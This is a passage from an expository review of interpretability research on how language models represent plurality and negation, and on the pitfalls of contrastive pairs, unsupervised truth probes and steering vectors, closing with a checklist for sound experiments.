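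The reversal experiment in BERT suggests an axis with singular at one end and plural at the other. If singular subjects had number coordinates of zero, multiplying them by −4 would leave them at zero, and BERT would still choose "is" for them. But accuracy fell close to zero when the subject was the only clue, so singular subjects must have been on the opposite side of zero from plural ones. They could still have been closer to zero than plural subjects were, since a coordinate of −0.25 becomes +1 under the same change. Words without number were apparently near zero, since changing them did no harm. BERT and Pythia may simply differ, but the two studies also used different methods. Applying both methods to one model would show whether the model or the method matters.

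For verbs, even Pythia has a singular feature as well as a plural one. Singular is again the default, so the singular-verb feature is active unless something suppresses it. In most sentences, plural nouns acted mainly by suppressing this feature and less by promoting plural verbs.

### Several plural features, and some false leads

Pythia's plural features differ in meaning as well as strength. One is most active on words for people and organisations ("farmers", "voters", "companies"), another on words for objects ("lamps", "trucks", "wires"), and a third on words to do with art, learning and faith ("poems", "museums", "saints"). Similarly, the plural shift in word vectors depends on the noun's class. A plural direction learned only from nouns for people might therefore work less well on nouns for objects.

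The larger models came closer to having a single plural direction. Pythia had seven or eight relevant token-vector features for each type of sentence, while Gemma had one to three and Llama two or three. Each of the larger models had one feature that was strongest for every type of sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov think that the representation becomes simpler with scale, but three models from different families are too few to be sure.

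Pythia also spreads plural information too widely. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but a feature that promotes plural verbs appears on every later word of the clause because "lawyers" is plural. Removing this feature from the last word made the model favour singular verbs more. The opposite mistake is less severe in "The lawyer that the ministers", which fits the idea that only plural is actively marked.

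Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they added it at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". But without this intervention, the feature's strength depended on whether "dog", not "man", was singular or plural. So the model wasn't using the feature to match the verb to the subject, although the steering result alone would have suggested that it was.

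They had less success explaining how attention identifies the subject. They trained another autoencoder on the vectors that determine where one important head attends, then deleted its features one at a time. This weakened the link from noun to verb by more than half for 11.04 per cent of features, about as often as deleting random directions did (11.62 per cent). Grammatical number therefore has a fairly clear linear representation, but how the model selects the right noun is still unexplained.

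### "Mary and her sister"

Unlike agreement, which depends on the form of a word, the choice of pronoun often depends on how many people or things the speaker has in mind. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied this with sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The model can continue with "them" for both women or "her" for one of them. Every noun in the sentence is singular, so a plural-noun feature can't determine the pronoun by itself.

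They first measured the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one in about 350 prompts. The table gives the values calculated from their regression for cases where the two people differ in gender. A value of 1 would mean the model always chose the plural pronoun, and −1 always the singular.

| Second person or thing | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| A name ("Mary and David") | +0.33 | −0.34 |
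| A relative ("Mary and her brother") | +0.13 | −0.46 |
| An object ("Mary and her bike") | −0.53 | −0.63 |

Replacing "and" with "with" reverses the model's preference even though the sentence still mentions both people, so the preference doesn't depend only on the number of people mentioned. Human readers show similar preferences. They also find it easier to treat two things as a group when the things are of the same kind.

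Dang and colleagues then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible in Qwen3-1.7B. They made 300 prompts with two people and 300 with a person and an object, and kept only the two-person prompts for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. They swapped the output of one head at a time for its output on a prompt where an object replaced the second person, or "with" replaced "and", and measured how far the probability of "them" fell.

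Heads at three stages turned out to matter:

- A head in layer 13 links pronouns to the people they refer to, such as "her" to "Mary". It accounts for about 25 per cent of the difference in probability.
- A head in layer 17 attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". When "with" replaces "and", it almost ignores the second person.
- Two heads in layer 23 attend to both women before the model writes "them", but mainly to Mary when the second item is a bike.

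In the layer-23 heads, the difference in attention between the second item and the first correlated strongly with the preference for a plural pronoun (*r* = 0.78 and 0.77). Changing these heads' queries had no effect, but changing the information they read from "sister" greatly reduced the probability of "them". The model has therefore marked "sister" as part of a group, or at least as a suitable referent, before it predicts the pronoun. Dang and colleagues found similar heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium.

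Replacing "sister" with "bike" changes whether the second item forms a group with Mary, but it also changes whether John could wave at it, because the researchers deliberately chose verbs, such as "waved at" and "nodded at", that don't suit objects. A head that only detects people John could wave at would pass the same test. The comparison between "and" and "with" avoids this problem because both people remain in the sentence. A verb like "photographed" would also help, since John could photograph both Mary and her bike.

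This circuit could still contain a direction for "more than one", but the study didn't test for one. The heads show where the information comes from and where it goes, but what they pass on at "sister" might lie along one direction or many. The study also left the feed-forward networks largely unexamined, although changing a late one strongly affected the probability of "them".

### "They" for one person, and "the committee"

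Singular "they" separates grammatical number from reference, whereas an ordinary plural noun like "keys" is plural in both. In "Alex says they are tired", "they" is grammatically plural but may refer only to Alex. On that reading, a direction that follows grammar should give a plural value at "they", while one that follows reference should give a singular value. The choice of "are" can't distinguish the two directions, because "they" takes "are" whether it refers to one person or several.

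"The committee" is the opposite case, a singular noun for several people. British writers can use either "The committee has decided" or "The committee have decided", while American writers usually prefer "has". A model may give both verbs similar probabilities because the text doesn't show which variety of English it is written in, rather than because the model represents the committee as halfway between singular and plural. An experiment should therefore make the variety clear from the rest of the text.

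Several objects can also become one in the course of a sentence, even though none of the nouns changes. Dang and colleagues mention the instruction "Hook up the engine and the boxcar, and send it to Avon", where "it" refers to the train that the two parts form.

A plural direction learned from pairs like "key" and "keys" could be tested on all of these. If it gives a plural value at "sister" in "Mary and her sister", and a lower value in "Mary with her sister", then grammatical number and reference share at least part of their representation. If the value is singular in both phrases but plural at "they" in the sentence about Alex, the direction follows grammar alone. The test would have to account for the fact that models may use separate directions for nouns and pronouns.

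### How hard a case is plurality?

Grammatical number is among the better-supported examples of a concept that models both store and use linearly. Reversing a few coordinates makes BERT choose the wrong verb in nearly every sentence where the subject is the only clue, and adding one feature to a singular noun in Llama produces most of the shift towards a plural verb. Number is a hard case only for the claim that one dimension is enough, because the directions differ between nouns and verbs, and in some models between kinds of noun. For these directions to be useful, attention must also carry the value from the right noun.

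Plural reference is harder because a model has to group people or things together before it can treat them as several, and the grouping depends on words such as "and" and on what the things are. Researchers have found some of the attention heads involved, but have not established whether the result has its own direction.

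## What do contrastive pairs reveal, and how can they mislead?

Contrastive pairs reveal what changes consistently in a model's activations when a researcher changes one thing in a text. They mislead when that edit also changes other things, or when averaging over pairs cancels the effect of interest. Averaging is especially risky for negation, because "not" lowers the valence of "good" and raises that of "bad".

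### What subtraction cancels

Suppose that an activation is roughly the sum of a topic *t*, the property of interest *c* and everything else *e*. Two texts in a pair share the topic, so subtracting their activations gives

*a*₁ − *a*₂ = (*c*₁ − *c*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

Taking the difference within a contrastive pair removes the shared topic but leaves the side effects of changing the sentence. Averaging over more pairs shrinks the side effects that vary from pair to pair, such as a quirk of one film title, but not those that are the same in every pair, such as an extra word.

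*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean of the differences between pairs equals the difference between the two sets' means, so pairing doesn't change the average. Pairing is useful because it gives both sets the same topics and lets the researcher look at each difference before averaging.

### An average that loses the effect of "not"

The invented valences from earlier show how contrastive pairs can mislead. In the table, the first coordinate is the valence, and the second is 1 when "not" is present and 0 otherwise.

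| | Without "not" | With "not" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| "bad" | (−2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 1) |
| "good" minus "bad" | (4, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | (−5.5, 0) |

The changes for "good" and "bad" have a cosine of about −0.76, so they point in largely opposite directions. Their mean, (−0.25, 1), keeps the component that marks "not", but the changes in valence nearly cancel. A researcher who saw only the mean might therefore conclude that negation hardly affects valence.

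The result also depends on the list of adjectives. If four fifths of them are positive, the mean is (−1.9, 1), and "not" looks like a negative word.

The bottom right entry of the table avoids both problems. It is the change for "good" minus the change for "bad", so the mark of "not" cancels and the effect on valence remains. The entry would be zero if "not" shifted every word by the same amount, and its first coordinate would be −8 if "not" reversed valence exactly. A four-cell design that crosses the word's valence with the phrase's polarity can therefore detect an effect that the average hides. The design needs many adjectives, because "not bad" is a stock phrase and may behave unusually.

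Looking at the individual differences would also expose the problem here, but comparing them only by cosine can miss it. If the mark of "not" were 10 instead of 1, the two changes would be (−3, 10) and (2.5, 10), with a cosine of 0.86. They would look similar even though they move valence in opposite directions. The shared negation signal that Yoon and colleagues found in Gemma could hide such disagreements. Researchers should therefore also project each difference onto a valence direction learned from other texts.

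### Side effects of changing one thing

Adding "not" before "good" moves "good" and every later word along by one position. Models encode word position, so the difference at "good" includes a change of position as well as negation. Putting a neutral word where "not" would go, as Zhou and colleagues did with "indeed", keeps the positions the same. But "indeed" adds emphasis, so the difference then includes a loss of emphasis. A difference that remains across several neutral words, such as "indeed", "also" and "still", is more likely to come from negation.

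A contrastive pair can't vary sarcasm alone, because changing the event also changes the event's valence, and changing the wording also changes the literal valence.

A four-cell design helps here too, with praise and criticism after both good and bad events. If the valence reading depends only on the event, replacing a good event with a bad one, such as a late train, lowers the reading by the same amount for praise and for criticism. Unequal drops would mean that the combination of event and words matters, but identifying the speaker's intention would still require examples of sincere praise after a bad event, which the existing sarcasm triplets lack.

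A singular sentence and its plural counterpart usually differ in the noun's ending, its token and the verb, as well as in number. In a model that processes text from left to right, the verb can't affect the activation at the noun, because the verb comes later. Using irregular plurals such as "mice" avoids the regular ending, and comparing "this sheep" with "these sheep" keeps the noun identical.

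Verbs can help separate number from the ending *-s*. If *N* is the effect of plural and *S* the effect of the ending, "keys" minus "key" gives *N* + *S*, while "walk" minus "walks" gives *N* − *S*. The average of the two is *N*. This assumes that nouns and verbs share a number direction. In BERT they don't, so the average would blend two directions there.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method searches for a truth direction using contrastive pairs, without labels for which statements are true. To make a pair, they attach "Yes" to one copy of a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and "No" to the other, so that one text is true and the other false.

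The texts also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The activations still carry information about truth after this step, as long as "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and "No" to others.

A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

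[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero, but so do 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false. For the evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

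Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for reading the answer from the models' outputs and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. When wrongly answered questions came first in the prompt, the output accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82 per cent. The probe therefore seems to detect knowledge in the model even when the output is wrong. However, Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

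Another of their results suggests that the loss contributes little. Taking the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, without using the rule that probabilities should add up to 1, gave 70.1 per cent, so most of the success seems to come from the pairs and from subtracting the averages.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the question. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question mentions a dog, and the reverse when it doesn't. These probabilities are always confident and add up to 1, so the loss is zero even though they don't depend on which answer is true.

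The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A linear probe could express one only if the model had a direction for the XOR of "mentions a dog" and the final word. This is possible, since Marks's experiments suggest that models often have directions for XORs with no obvious use. Subtracting the averages wouldn't remove such a direction. Truth has the same form, because a statement like "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true when its final word matches the correct answer. A step that removed every XOR with the final word would therefore remove truth as well.

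The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Farquhar and colleagues mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised methods' accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50 per cent. Principal components and clustering instead separated the prompts by which word had been added. Contrast-consistent search did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values.

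Real data is unlikely to contain random words like these, so they also randomly inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-trained model, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

In a subtler version of the prompt, Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes matched her answers about companies, while the other unsupervised methods still mostly matched the correct ones.

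The probes may be detecting matching words rather than Alice's beliefs. In the version with an explicit opinion, the prompt contains both "Alice thinks it is positive" and "I think it is positive", so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the two sentiment words match. Farquhar and colleagues mention this possibility. Either way, the probe has found something other than the sentiment of the review.

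They also found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, improved when the prompt told the model to take questions literally. They regard this instruction as irrelevant to what the model knows. But Burns and colleagues had said their method requires the model to evaluate the truth of the text. An instruction to be literal could plausibly encourage that, so this experiment is weaker evidence against the method.

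### Can the method be repaired?

Burns suggested that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own.

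According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, and the method then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. Subtracting separate averages for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts would remove the distracting difference between them. But a researcher has to find the relevant groups first, and removing the effect of Alice's opinion would not remove the effect of other people's opinions.

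Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check the probe's consistency instead of trying to improve its accuracy. They take a statement A and an opposing statement B, and follow each with "Yes" and "No". This gives four inputs, much like the four-cell design above. Their contradiction index is

*p*(A, Yes) × *p*(B, Yes) + *p*(A, No) × *p*(B, No).

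For a contrastive pair of statements, A and B, the index is high when the probe accepts both or rejects both. It is the product of the two agreement scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If agreement with A scores 0.92 and agreement with B scores 0.14, and the "No" scores are the complements, the index is 0.20. With agreement scores of 0.85 and 0.88, it is 0.77. A probe that detected only the final word, "Yes" or "No", would score 1.

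The statements were harmful and harmless claims. In the dataset built by negation, about half of each kind contained "not", so detecting the word would barely help to classify them. A control replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt". In the larger models, the replacement changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with a difference of only 0.07 between the negated pairs and a set that also included reworded pairs. An extra token in that position therefore can't explain the results by itself, although "ttt" also makes the sentence strange. The smaller models are less informative because few of their layers separated the claims well.

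This check doesn't answer the main objection. A probe that followed Alice's opinions could pass it, provided that Alice was consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. Labels are usually available for negation, sarcasm and plurality, so there is little reason not to use them. The experiments still matter for labelled data, because a probe trained on labels can learn a distracting feature that always occurs with the label.

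### When vectors from pairs change the output

Even with labels, adding a vector made from pairs often has the wrong effect. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and attitudes, such as honesty. For each set, they made a vector by averaging the difference in activations between answers that did and didn't show the trait, over 250 pairs. They then added the vector on 500 new questions and measured how much the model's preference for the answer showing the trait rose.

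The average effect was positive, but the preference moved in the wrong direction in about a third of cases. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

Two measurements on the training pairs predicted which datasets would show larger effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. They were how closely the individual differences aligned with their mean and how well the mean direction separated the two classes of activations.

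The invented values for "not" fit this pattern. The changes for "good" and "bad" have cosines of only 0.54 and 0.14 with their mean, (−0.25, 1). Adding the mean slightly lowers the valence of both words, which is correct for "good", but negating "bad" should raise its valence.

High agreement between pairs doesn't show that a vector captures the intended property, because pairs also agree when they share a side effect. A reproducible vector doesn't show this either. Braun and colleagues found that with 200 to 500 pairs, different samples from the same dataset gave almost identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But when they combined the same samples with seven kinds of prompt, which had different instructions and examples, the similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. These vectors steered the model about equally well, so they may share a small useful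 component and differ mostly in what the prompt format adds.

All of this comes from one older model and multiple-choice questions. The reasons to expect agreement to matter apply generally, but the figure of one third may not.

### Where to read the activations

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of pairs. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) made vectors from different parts of the same kinds of text in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used these vectors to try to make the models mention things like cats or coffee, adopt a tone, refuse requests or talk nonsense. The table gives the average share of outputs that showed the behaviour and were still readable.

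| Text used to make the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and an answer that shows it | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Steering worked best with activations taken from the end of the prompt, just before the model started to write. Activations from finished answers worked poorly, even though the answers contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations for steering come from the point where a model is about to produce something. The figures use the best layer and strength for each condition, so they overstate what a fixed layer and strength would achieve, but the comparison between conditions is fair.

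This limits what we can conclude from the failed attempts to steer towards sarcasm. Liu, Zhan and colleagues took their vectors from the last token of finished texts, which resembles one of the weakest conditions in the table. Vectors taken from prompts that were about to lead to a sarcastic reply might have worked better.

Ye and colleagues also improved the vectors with a new kind of pair. They took the activation for a prompt containing an instruction, some examples, a question and the start of an answer, then subtracted the activation for the question and the start of the answer alone. Compared with an ordinary contrast, this raised success with simple averages from 60 to 86 per cent in Gemma, from 35 to 55 in Llama and from 58 to 73 in Qwen. But the first prompt is much longer, so the difference includes everything that the instruction and examples add. The new vectors therefore don't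 isolate one concept any better, even though they change the output more effectively.

### Building and filtering the pairs

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the pairs. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they gave the model clues to a word-guessing game. "Money, finance, teller, account" suggests "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" suggests "treasury". Both lists start with the same two clues to keep the topic the same. They then removed near-duplicates and any pairs that revealed the answer or whose members differed in length by more than two tokens, which left about 130 of every 500 pairs.

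A judge scored the resulting shift towards the target word from 0 to 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors averaged 1.28 on sentences that already suggested the target, 0.66 on sentences that suggested the other word and 0.18 on unrelated sentences. The sentences that suggested the other word are the hardest test, because the vectors have to change the model's choice of word, and they only partly succeeded.

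One filter dropped contrasts that a linear probe separated with an AUROC below 0.70. That makes sense for building a tool, but it would bias a test of the linear representation hypothesis by excluding concepts without a clear direction. Removing differences that disagree with the majority would be even worse for studying negation. In a list of mostly positive adjectives, "not bad" would look like a faulty example, and deleting it would remove the evidence that "not" reverses valence.

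### A checklist for a sound test

- Cross the two factors, such as word valence and polarity, and compare the changes, because an average over "good" and "bad" loses the effect of "not".
- Project individual differences onto the property of interest before averaging or filtering, because a large shared mark can make opposite effects look alike.
- Put a neutral word where "not" would go, so that length and position stay the same.
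- For sarcasm, vary the event, the words and the speaker's sincerity separately, because changing any one pair of texts changes at least two of them.
- For plurality, include nouns like "mice" and "sheep", so that the direction can't depend on the ending *-s*.
- Add an irrelevant feature at random, like "Banana" and "Shed", and check that the direction ignores it.
- Repeat the test with other prompts and tokens, because a vector can be stable across samples and still depend on the format.
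- When steering, report how many cases move the wrong way, because a positive average can hide a third of them.
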